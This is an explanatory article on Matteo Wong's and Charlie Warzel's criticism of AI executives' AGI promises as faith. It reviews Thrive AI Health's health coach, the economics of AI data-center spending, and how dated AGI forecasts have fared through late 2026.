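# Matteo Wong on AGI and superintelligence promises as a kind of faith

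## Matteo Wong's reporting and Charlie Warzel's essay on Thrive AI Health

Matteo Wong is a staff writer at The Atlantic, an American magazine, and covers artificial intelligence (AI). Wong joined its science, technology and health team as an assistant editor in June 2022, soon after graduating from Harvard, as Ahmed reported in *The Atlantic hires Wong as assistant editor* (2022). Wong later became an associate editor and, in 2024, a staff writer. In essays from 2024 to 2026, Wong compared AI executives' language to prophecy and argued that they ask the public and investors to have faith in future systems. "Faith" in this debate means trust in a promised result that today's products cannot confirm.

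The promised systems are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Companies define it differently, so two executives who both predict AGI may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

Much of the confidence that such systems will arrive comes from scaling laws, which describe the measured fall in a model's prediction error as computing power, data and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error in guessing the next word falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by about 0.89. The gain is small but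 steady, so companies could plan around it. The law doesn't establish which abilities a model has at a given level of error, or whether scaling will ever produce AGI.

Wong's main essays on the theme are, by date:

- *Silicon Valley's Trillion-Dollar Leap of Faith* (July 2024), on the cost of building AI
- *The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date* (October 2024), on executives who put dates on their predictions
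- *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (August 2025), on "doomers", an informal name for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe
- *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (early 2026), on AGI as a goal that the industry defines loosely

Wong's colleague Charlie Warzel wrote *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith* (Warzel, 2024), which readers easily take for part of this series. Warzel interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington about a company they had just announced. The essay belongs beside Wong's work because it makes the same kind of criticism about something much smaller than AGI. Altman and Huffington were promising a health coach, and two years later it is possible to look at what they delivered.

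The Atlantic discloses that it has a corporate partnership with OpenAI. It signed the deal in the spring of 2024, and its chief executive defended the decision in an interview that Scire (2024) published as *If it's good for the company now, work with them*. Time, which ran Altman and Huffington's announcement, also has a licensing agreement with OpenAI and noted it at the foot of their article. Both the pitch and the attack on it therefore appeared in magazines with commercial ties to OpenAI. The Atlantic's tie doesn't seem to have softened Warzel's essay, in which he asks outright whether people should want OpenAI inside their health-care system, given its governance problems and leaks.

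### What Altman and Huffington promised

The lead investors in the company, Thrive AI Health, were the OpenAI Startup Fund and Thrive Global, Huffington's behavior-change business. The Alice L. Walton Foundation also invested. The founders did not disclose the amount, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI Startup Fund, Arianna Huffington back new AI health coach venture*. They chose DeCarlos Love, who had worked on wearable devices at Google, as chief executive.

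Altman and Huffington made the case for the company in their Time op-ed, *AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*. They wrote that some 129 million Americans have at least one major chronic disease, and that daily habits of sleep, food, movement, stress management and social connection shape health, along with genes and medical care. Changing habits is hard, they argued, but advice tailored to each person can make it easier, and AI can produce such advice cheaply for everyone. The AI coach would learn from peer-reviewed science, Thrive's "Microsteps" method (very small daily acts that add up to habits), and whatever biometric, laboratory and medical data the user chose to share. It might tell someone to replace a third afternoon soda with water and lemon, or remind a busy diabetic to take medication.

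The op-ed then went further. Altman and Huffington compared AI's future place in health care to the infrastructure that the New Deal, the American public-works and welfare program of the 1930s, built across the country. They wrote of a chance to "finally reverse the trend lines on chronic diseases." A reminder about soda is modest software, but to reverse a national trend in diabetes, such reminders would have to change what millions of people do, for years. The op-ed offered no trial in which an AI coach had produced such a lasting change in anyone.

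Huffington explained the social aim more fully in Fortune's launch report, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Thrive Global's Arianna Huffington* (Mikhail, 2024). She said the company wanted to give everyone what the richest one percent already know and practice, and that human coaches could never reach so many people. The company had no evidence for the product at launch, but it had engaged Gbenga Ogedegbe, a professor of population health at NYU Langone, to test it with underserved groups.

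### What they could not say

Warzel went into the interview thinking the coach was vaporware, an announced product that does not exist. Nobody could download it, and the founders gave no launch date. He asked what form it would take, such as a smartwatch app, a chatbot or a voice assistant, and by his account neither founder could answer. Huffington said it would be available "through every possible mode," perhaps inside workplace software such as Microsoft Teams or Slack.

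On this point the essay is slightly harsher on them than the record supports. The op-ed had already said that the coach would be available as a mobile app and within the products Thrive Global sells to employers. That product description is thin, but it gave later readers something to check.

Warzel pressed the pair on privacy. Altman said that he and others in the field had been surprised by how willingly people share personal details with a language model, and that he had read accounts on Reddit from users who told a chatbot things they could not tell a friend. Warzel did not find this reassuring, since insurers and data brokers would want the same information. Altman replied that the company would have to make clear what it trains on and what it stores, and that in his experience people understand this pretty well. Warzel then raised the possibility that an employer could collect the data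 and use it against staff. Altman suggested that society might one day create an "AI privilege," like the legal protection for what a patient tells a doctor. This was a weak answer to Warzel's question about what safeguards the company would apply, because the law Altman described did not exist and the company could not pass it.

The founders had a better reply on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. They said that models had improved, and that a coach limited to a narrow body of knowledge, about habits and not diagnoses, could give good recommendations. Narrowing the task is a sensible way to reduce error, although Warzel thought that hallucination would still be possible. But the founders did not keep to the narrow task. Altman told Warzel that he had joined the project partly because of stories from people who had used ChatGPT to work out a diagnosis,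 and the op-ed's leading example involved a diabetic's medication.

At the end, Warzel asked why people should trust Altman and Huffington. Huffington answered that the coach would be personal enough to meet needs that the present health system does not. Altman said that making people healthier is one of the few uses in which AI can transform the world. Warzel judged both answers earnest. Both are reasons to want the product, but neither shows that Altman and Huffington would handle medical records well.

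### Warzel's argument

Warzel drew a more general argument from this interview. He observed that since the 1950s, people have expected AI's most important effects to come in the future, so they judge each new system partly on its merits and partly on what it seems to foretell. This lets companies excuse faults, such as chatbots inventing facts or image generators drawing too many teeth, as kinks that the next model will fix. Warzel cited a slogan he credited to the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that the models "just want to learn," meaning that enough money, computing power and data will keep making them more capable.

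If every current fault is temporary, none counts against the promise. A product that does not exist yet is even harder to criticize, because critics have nothing to examine. Warzel admitted that he could not evaluate Thrive's coach either. It might turn out like Juicero, a heavily funded startup whose expensive juice press did little that hands could not do. It might lead to a data breach, become a small widget that sends recipes, or be the first truly great AI app. He had suspicions but no way to test them. He summarized the industry's request as "Judge us not by what you see, but by what we imagine." Since listeners cannot evaluate the product, they can only judge the people pitching it, and belief depends on whether they trust those people.

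He wrote that faith is a powerful motive for progress and widens people's sense of what is possible. But he objected to blind faith, which gives leverage to those who stand to profit and makes room for delusion and for grifters. The leaders of a faith-based industry can also keep pointing to the next promise whenever one comes due.

Jathan Sadowski, an Australian scholar, took a similar view of the launch but focused on its commercial side. In the ADM+S Centre's *Why an AI health coach won't solve the world's chronic disease problems*, he called the op-ed an advertorial and described AI as often "a solution looking for problems." Investors had by then begun to ask publicly whether revenue would ever justify the spending.

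The weakest step in Warzel's argument is his first inference, that belief in improvement is faith because companies excuse faults by pointing to the future. Someone who has watched a technology improve for several years and expects it to keep improving is extrapolating from a record. Warzel partly concedes this when he says that many of the models did get better, though he adds that old problems and new ones kept appearing. The extrapolation has proved broadly right. The language models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of July 2024, and a reader who had dismissed all talk of improvement as salesmanship would have been badly wrong.

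The record of improving models supports a forecast that models will keep improving, but it gives much less support to a forecast that Americans will sleep more and eat less sugar because a model told them to. That outcome depends on whether people keep using the coach and follow its recommendations, which scaling laws don't measure. Warzel's criticism is strongest when a company uses a real technical trend to make a promised social result seem credible, even though the trend doesn't measure that result.

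### What the company released

For some months, the suspicion that the coach was vaporware looked right. In November 2024, TechCrunch found a demo on the company's website. It resembled ChatGPT, with suggested questions about sleep and heart rate and boxes for age, weight and medical conditions, but most of it did not work. LinkedIn listed fewer than ten employees for the company. TechRadar's *The AI health coach from OpenAI and Arianna Huffington* described the demo as apparently released by accident and the product as possibly not ready.

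In January 2025 the drug maker Eli Lilly also invested in Thrive AI Health, as Mikhail and Ajemian reported in *Arianna Huffington's Thrive Global inks novel partnership with pharma giant Eli Lilly* (2025). Under a separate agreement with Thrive Global, Lilly would offer Thrive's recipes, videos and lifestyle advice on LillyDirect, its website for patients requesting prescriptions.

By the turn of 2026, Thrive Global was selling the coach to employers as part of a platform. *A personalized approach to employee health & productivity* lists round-the-clock support and a plan fitted to each user's goals, and has a button to request a demonstration. The platform connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams, the two programs Huffington had named to Warzel. On its homepage, Thrive Global invites users to share health goals and data from wearable devices, which the coach uses for its daily guidance. Neither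 page offers the coach to the general public as a separate app.

So the product exists and can no longer be called vaporware. It is closest to the third of Warzel's guesses, a useful widget inside other software. His question about employers has also become more pressing, because employers are Thrive Global's customers. The platform shows their administrators "organizational wellbeing trends." This is the situation Warzel had asked Altman to imagine, though it is not evidence that any employer has misused an individual's data.

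The larger promise has not changed. Huffington says on the homepage that Thrive has "cracked the code on behavior change," and the company advertises a 58 percent improvement in stress. That figure covers the whole platform, and the company gives no comparison group or method of measurement for it. Neither page reports any effect of the coach on blood sugar, blood pressure or another marker of chronic disease. Thrive Global may now be better able to collect such data. Pennic (2026) reports in *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test* that in October 2026 Thrive Global and the laboratory company Labcorp began selling a test panel that covers cholesterol-carrying particles, inflammation, average blood sugar, blood pressure and body mass index, and pairs the results with Microsteps.

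Meanwhile, much bigger companies entered the same business. OpenAI announced its own health product that January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July it began opening the product to adults across the United States, who can connect medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Google (2026) said in May that its Health Coach was becoming available worldwide. Warzel had doubted that anyone beyond ChatGPT's keenest users would trust a chatbot with intimate medical details, but Altman seems to have judged more accurately what people would be willing to share.

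### Whether the advice helps

People's willingness to ask a chatbot about their health doesn't show that they benefit from it. Altman had been impressed by stories of people working out what was wrong with them by typing their symptoms into a chatbot. The most careful test of whether this works is a randomized experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked them to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

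When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversation because users left out important details and did not always pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among other suggestions.

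All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The finding still weakens the founders' reply on hallucination, because a more accurate model does not make up for a user leaving out the decisive symptom. It is less relevant to a coach that sticks to sleep and diet, where a bad suggestion usually does little harm.

A trial outside Thrive found more encouraging results for that kind of coaching. Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly assigned 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes to a program led by human coaches or to an automated one that used an app and a digital scale to send personalized prompts about weight, activity and food. After a year, 31.7 percent of the automated group and 31.9 percent of the human-coached group had met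 the program's targets, which combined blood sugar with weight loss and exercise. This is close to what Altman and Huffington had said AI could do, although the app sent tailored notifications and was not a conversational chatbot. But about two-thirds of the participants in each group missed the targets, so the New Deal comparison went far beyond the evidence. The trial also had no group without a program, so it cannot show how much either kind of coaching helped compared with none.

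## Spending on AI ahead of the returns

Thrive AI Health was a small venture, and few people stood to lose much if its promise failed. Wong's essay *Silicon Valley's Trillion-Dollar Leap of Faith*, published in The Atlantic on July 29, 2024, is about a far more expensive promise. Low (2024) reposted the full text in *AI* under Wong's name a week later.

According to Wong, the companies had decided that the best way to improve generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was to build bigger models, which need more chips, data centers and electricity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had predicted that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027. Sales in 2024 fell far short of such sums, so the case for spending depended on AI transforming the economy in the future.

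Wong called this a "trillion-dollar tautology," in which AI's potential justifies any expense because its backers will spend anything to realize it. The best evidence came from an optimist, Tony Kim, head of technology investment at the asset manager BlackRock. He told Wong that "you need to believe that these technologies and capabilities keep going," and that this takes a lot of investment.

"Tautology" is too strong a word for this reasoning, because a company can build the bigger model and find that it is no better or that nobody will pay for it. But the executives Wong quoted named no result that would make them stop. Altman had said of the amount OpenAI spends, "I don't care."

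### From prediction error to profit

The companies' confidence in bigger models rests largely on scaling laws. Taken literally, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured means that halving a model's prediction error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Investors can accept this if small reductions in error bring large gains in ability, as such reductions often have.

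But for a company to profit, the lower error must also produce abilities that customers will pay for, at a price above the cost of running the model, even while rivals sell something similar. Scaling laws don't predict any of this. Price cuts for new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Competition can pass much of the gain from a better model to its users, even when the model improves exactly as predicted.

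Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whose work Wong cited, made a similar point in remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *The generative AI buildout, overcapacity and what history tells us*. Acemoglu said it was unclear what doubling AI's capabilities would do economically. He also suspected that the current design of language models might have severe limits, and said relying on it took "a big leap of faith." Models have since gone well past what most people expected in 2024, but Acemoglu's economic question doesn't depend on where the technical limits lie.

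### The doubts Wong collected

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI infrastructure would cost more than $1 trillion within several years. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Covello asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" and objected that replacing low-wage workers with very costly technology reversed the pattern of earlier transitions. He told Wong that AI would have to do things people had not been able to do before, and that the leading models largely could not. He was judging the models of mid-2024. AI now solves problems that had defeated specialists, so his judgment no longer holds, but solving them may not earn back a trillion dollars.

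David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue the industry needed. He took the expected annual sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and doubled them to cover the other costs of data centers. He then doubled that figure so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin. The total was about $600 billion, and the industry was roughly $500 billion short.

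Wong described the $600 billion as annual revenue, while Axios described it more narrowly, as the revenue needed to make up for infrastructure investment in 2024 alone. The difference matters because a data center earns money for several years. The two descriptions are equivalent only if companies spend the same amount every year, and they have spent more.

Analysts at Barclays, another bank, calculated that the planned spending would support 12,000 products on the scale of ChatGPT, and expected far fewer to appear. The comparison has proved a poor guide to demand because it assumed products like the chatbot of 2024. Computing power was scarce in 2026. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity, and Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

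Moody's Ratings, a credit-rating agency, had estimated that new data centers worldwide would cost trillions of dollars. Raj Joshi, a senior vice president there, told Wong that investors might lose some enthusiasm if the technology companies' balance sheets became shaky.

Wong also cited Acemoglu's finding that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity could be far too high and premature. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. About a fifth of tasks were exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 percent, productivity would rise by roughly 0.66 percent over the decade. AI also attracts investment, so the gain in gross domestic product (GDP) is somewhat larger,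 between 1.1 and 1.6 percent over ten years, as reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

The multiplication is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 4.6 percent. That figure reflects what researchers thought AI could do in 2024 and is probably too low for the systems of late 2026. The method also counts only savings on existing tasks, not new products and discoveries, where the optimists expect most of the value. The consultancy McKinsey, for instance, had estimated that generative AI could eventually add almost $8 trillion a year to the world economy.

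Wong's last figure was OpenAI's expected loss for 2024, which The Information, a technology news site, put at up to $5 billion. OpenAI now loses about twice that in a quarter.

### Why the companies kept spending

Investors were nervous before the essay appeared. Technology shares fell in the last full week of July 2024, and Kopytoff (2024), in *This week's tech selloff shows Wall Street is getting nervous*, read the fall as a sign that investors expected profits later than they had hoped. On an earnings call that week, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, gave the industry's standard reply that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for Alphabet than the risk of overinvesting, because the company could put spare infrastructure to other uses.

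Many investors accepted this reply, and for Alphabet it was reasonable. Alphabet can use surplus servers in its search, video and cloud businesses, but if it has too few, it may lose customers for good. The argument is weaker for a company such as OpenAI, which has no older business to cover the cost of building too much. And when every large company reasons this way, together they can build more than the market needs, even if each made a sensible decision.

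Wong also saw this motive and thought fear of missing out might be "even more important" than messianic belief. This complicates the essay's title. An executive who doubts that AGI is near may still spend heavily because a competitor is doing so, which requires only a belief that being late would be costly, not faith in the technology.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Wong wrote in 2024 that AI required resources on the scale of the moon missions and the interstate highways. AI spending has since passed both as a share of the economy. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal put that year's planned AI spending by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at $670 billion, or 2.1 percent of American GDP, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*. The highways had taken 0.4 percent and the moon landing 0.2 percent, while the railroads of the 1850s had taken 2 percent. By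 October the four companies had raised their plans for the year to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

Revenue has grown quickly as well. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Anthropic took in $17 billion. A rough comparison for the first nine months of the year sets the two companies' combined revenue, about $56 billion, against the more than $515 billion that the four big companies spent on capital projects. That is about 11 cents of revenue for each dollar of spending. The trend looks better when the latest quarter is set beside the same quarter a year earlier, with some of the older figures worked back from reported growth rates:

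| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | about $114 billion | over $210 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| The two companies' revenue as a share of that spending | about 4 percent | about 13 percent |

The comparison shows that sales of AI models are growing much faster than the spending, from a very low base, but it can't show whether the spending will pay off. Data centers last for years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to cover one year's construction. Some of the spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. The revenue figures leave out what the four companies earn from AI themselves, through cloud services and better-targeted advertising. Simply adding that income would count some money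 twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay cloud companies for computing power. The two developers' figures also aren't fully comparable. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts all the sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

Wong's sales forecast has held so far. Wong thought chatbots were unlikely to bring in $600 billion a year within the next few years, and the two leading developers together bring in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. But Wong underestimated the value of doing existing work faster and cheaper, writing that it "can provide only so much value." Anthropic built its lead among business customers largely on coding tools, which do just that.

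Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that can be converted into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. The larger risk is the roughly $895 billion Anthropic has promised to spend, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

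OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although it shrank relative to sales. Its projections have also been hard for outsiders to rely on. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

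A developer's revenue is money its customers spend, and it doesn't show that they benefit. In 2025 there was little sign that most of them did. MIT researchers found that 95 percent of companies got no return from their generative AI pilot programs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In October of that year the Yale Budget Lab, a research group, found no discernible disruption of the broader American labor market since ChatGPT's release. Both findings suggest that no transformation had happened by then. They can't show what customers gain now, because the models have since improved and both developers' sales have multiplied.

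### Who bears the risk

In 2024 Wong thought the biggest companies could spend exorbitant sums "and be largely fine," but that their bank accounts might eventually begin to thin, which has now happened. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over the latest 12 months, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Alphabet's and Meta's were negative in the third quarter, and only Microsoft's remained comfortably positive. These four companies and the software company Oracle had borrowed $326 billion during the year, three times the total for 2025. Pichai's reply was more persuasive when companies like Alphabet could pay for a mistake with their own cash.

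By autumn 2025, Wong was already worried about what an AI crash would do to people outside the AI companies. He and Warzel wrote about this in *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* for The Atlantic. In passages quoted in NextDraft's *Crash and Learn?*, they wrote that AI spending was adding more to American GDP growth than all consumer spending and, by one calculation, accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Technology companies' share of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen from 22 percent to about a third, while their share of its profits had hardly changed. Wong and Warzel compared the country's position to "a sort of benevolent hostage situation."

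The 92 percent figure doesn't mean that the economy would have stood still without AI, since some of the money would have gone into other investments and the United States imports much of the equipment. The wider worry about AI spending doesn't depend on that figure. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that capital spending will take about 94 percent of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40 percent in 2023, according to Global Rift. That leaves the companies little spare cash, so they have to borrow more, and savers who own no AI shares may still hold the bonds through a pension fund.

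Wong conceded in 2024 that even a bubble would leave something useful behind, because later startups might rent the surplus computing power cheaply. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the telecommunications boom of the 1990s are precedents. Both ruined investors but left networks that people used for generations. But AI chips, which made up about half the cost of a data center in Cahn's calculation, lose their value much faster than railway track or buried cable. The buildings and power connections would keep their value longer.

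## Predicted dates for AGI and how they have held up

AI chips lose value quickly, so the people paying for them need to know when the promised systems will arrive. By autumn 2024, leaders of the field had begun to give dates. Wong examined these dates in *The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date* (The Atlantic, October 17, 2024) and wrote that the forecasters had fashioned themselves as "modern messiahs and their products as deities."

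Wong discussed four forecasts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his on the company's podcast in August. *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) discusses superintelligence, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) discusses what Amodei calls "powerful AI." The fourth forecast came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and usually the most skeptical of the group. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, quoted him that October.

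| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI | "in the next decade" | He "wouldn't be surprised" |
| Altman | Superintelligence | "in a few thousand days (!)" | "It is possible"; "it may take longer" |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | "as early as 2026" | It "could" come then, or take "much longer" |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade" | "it could take much longer than that" |

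The four men were predicting different things. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks, which is much more than LeCun's "human-level AI" requires. Amodei's date, the earliest in the table, is therefore for one of the most demanding targets.

Wong gave Hassabis's date for AGI as 2030, which is a fair reading but a little firmer than what Hassabis said. Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's founders had conceived of AGI in 2010 as a 20-year project and said they were on track, which points to 2030. But he also spoke of "the next decade", which runs to 2034.

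Altman published his forecast of "a few thousand days" on September 23, 2024. Two thousand days from then is in March 2030, and three thousand is in December 2032. "A few" has no agreed upper limit, though, and five thousand days would run to June 2038. Only 803 days had passed by December 5, 2026, so the forecast could not yet have failed on any ordinary reading.

### Forecasts and fundraising

Wong suspected that the forecasts had more to do with money than with a discovery. Forecasting superintelligence helps to justify spending that sales can't cover, because a machine that could end disease would be worth almost any outlay. Investors then put in more money and expect a larger return. When ordinary sales fall short, executives have to promise something bigger, and rivals feel pressure to match it. Wong called this a rhetorical scaling law and suggested that a run of bold predictions might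 be a sign of strain in the industry.

TechSpot pointed out that Altman's post appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion. Anthropic was also raising money, and Transformer allowed that Amodei's essay could be seen as "an elaborate sales pitch." In March 2025, Fortune stated as fact that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

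This shows that Altman and Amodei had a motive, but not that the motive produced the forecasts. Transformer's view was that both men genuinely believe a world-changing invention is close and want other people to start preparing for it. That may well be right, but it doesn't refute Wong, because a sincere forecast can raise money as well as a cynical one. LeCun's forecast is harder to explain by a need to raise money. Meta pays for its AI research largely out of advertising, and LeCun had spent years playing down rival laboratories' claims, yet his date was close to theirs.

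Wong's further claim, that spending forces the forecasts to become bolder, has a mixed record. They did become bolder at first: between the autumn of 2024 and January 2025, Hassabis went from "as soon as 10 years" to "probably three to five years away," and Altman announced that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. But the change also had a technical reason, because developers had found that they could get good results by training models to reason through a problem before answering.

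Later in 2025, spending kept rising while some of the rhetoric became more restrained. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term," and Lockwood, who lists AGI predictions year by year, judged that the rhetoric about superintelligence had been scaled back significantly. If more spending always required larger promises, the promises should have grown.

Bold forecasts also do not reliably reassure investors. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared that superintelligence was arriving. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that in the same week the Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology shares, lost its entire gain for the year. This is weak evidence, because one bad week on the stock market has many causes. The timing does fit Wong's suspicion that the largest claims come when investors are nervous, although Wang's message was mostly a warning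 that people could lose control of the technology.

Wong ended the 2024 essay with its most useful point, that the executives had at least set themselves deadlines. Warzel had complained that a faith-based industry can always point to the next promise. Dates make that harder, but hedging them makes it easier again. A statement that something "could come as early as 2026" would still be true if it came in 2060. Readers can use the dates to check on progress, but no missed date would prove any of the four forecasters wrong.

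### The scattered forecasts of 2026

In *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, published on February 2 of the year Amodei had named, Wong (2026) found that forecasts for AGI no longer agreed. Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, had both said that such a system could be running by the end of 2026. Hassabis thought it might take another decade. Altman said in an interview that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" already.

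Less than two years earlier, these chief executives had made fairly similar forecasts. Now they disagreed about whether anyone had built a general intelligence, though their companies had been founded largely to build one. In a passage reproduced by the news digest Briefly, Wong took the disagreement as a sign of "exactly how squishy the notions of AGI, or powerful AI, or superintelligence really are."

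Much of the spread in predicted dates came from differences in wording. Hassabis had barely moved from his position of August 2024. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026), and thought it might need "one or two more breakthroughs." A person with that view can truthfully say that AGI may come in four years or that it may take ten. Amodei had also moved only slightly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published that same month, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but again added that it could take considerably longer. Altman differed most from the others because he said the goal had already been reached.

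LeCun's view also appears to have changed partly because he was talking about different things. His 2024 forecast was about human-level AI. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that when asked at a conference in India in February 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered, "Possibly not in mine," meaning his lifetime. He can hold both views if he expects a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, though he certainly sounded less hopeful in 2026.

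The confusion got worse after Wong's essay. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

Predictions of AGI could still have been hard to judge even if they had named a test. ARC Prize, an organization that runs reasoning benchmarks, tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning available from one step to the next. Someone who had defined AGI as a score of at least 90 percent on this test would still have to decide whether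 the adapter was allowed.

Predictions about particular kinds of work are easier to check. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year (by January 2027), reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. Wong's complaint about loose terms applies much less to these predictions, since an outsider can count how many developers still have jobs and see what work they do.

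### What AI could do by December 2026

In October 2024 Wong saw no recent breakthrough that would explain the executives' confidence, and he considered OpenAI's new reasoning models unproven. That doubt is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the hardest open problem in their field. Alpöge wrote that he guided the model through the proof, but that at some point "Claude began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

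In October OpenAI had already posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a remarkably high rate for research problems.

In 2024, Amodei said powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels. AI has clearly done the first. By January 2026 it was also doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including the company's own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The novels are harder to judge. The date that looked the most reckless of the four has turned out to be about right for mathematics and code.

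The 90 percent figure is a share of the programming, which is only part of research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The timelines depend heavily on how much of that work AI can take over, because a system that improves its successors with little human help could speed up all later progress.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest saw only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence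 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Neither Patel nor the AI Futures Project sells AI models, so the need to finance data centers doesn't explain their shorter forecasts.

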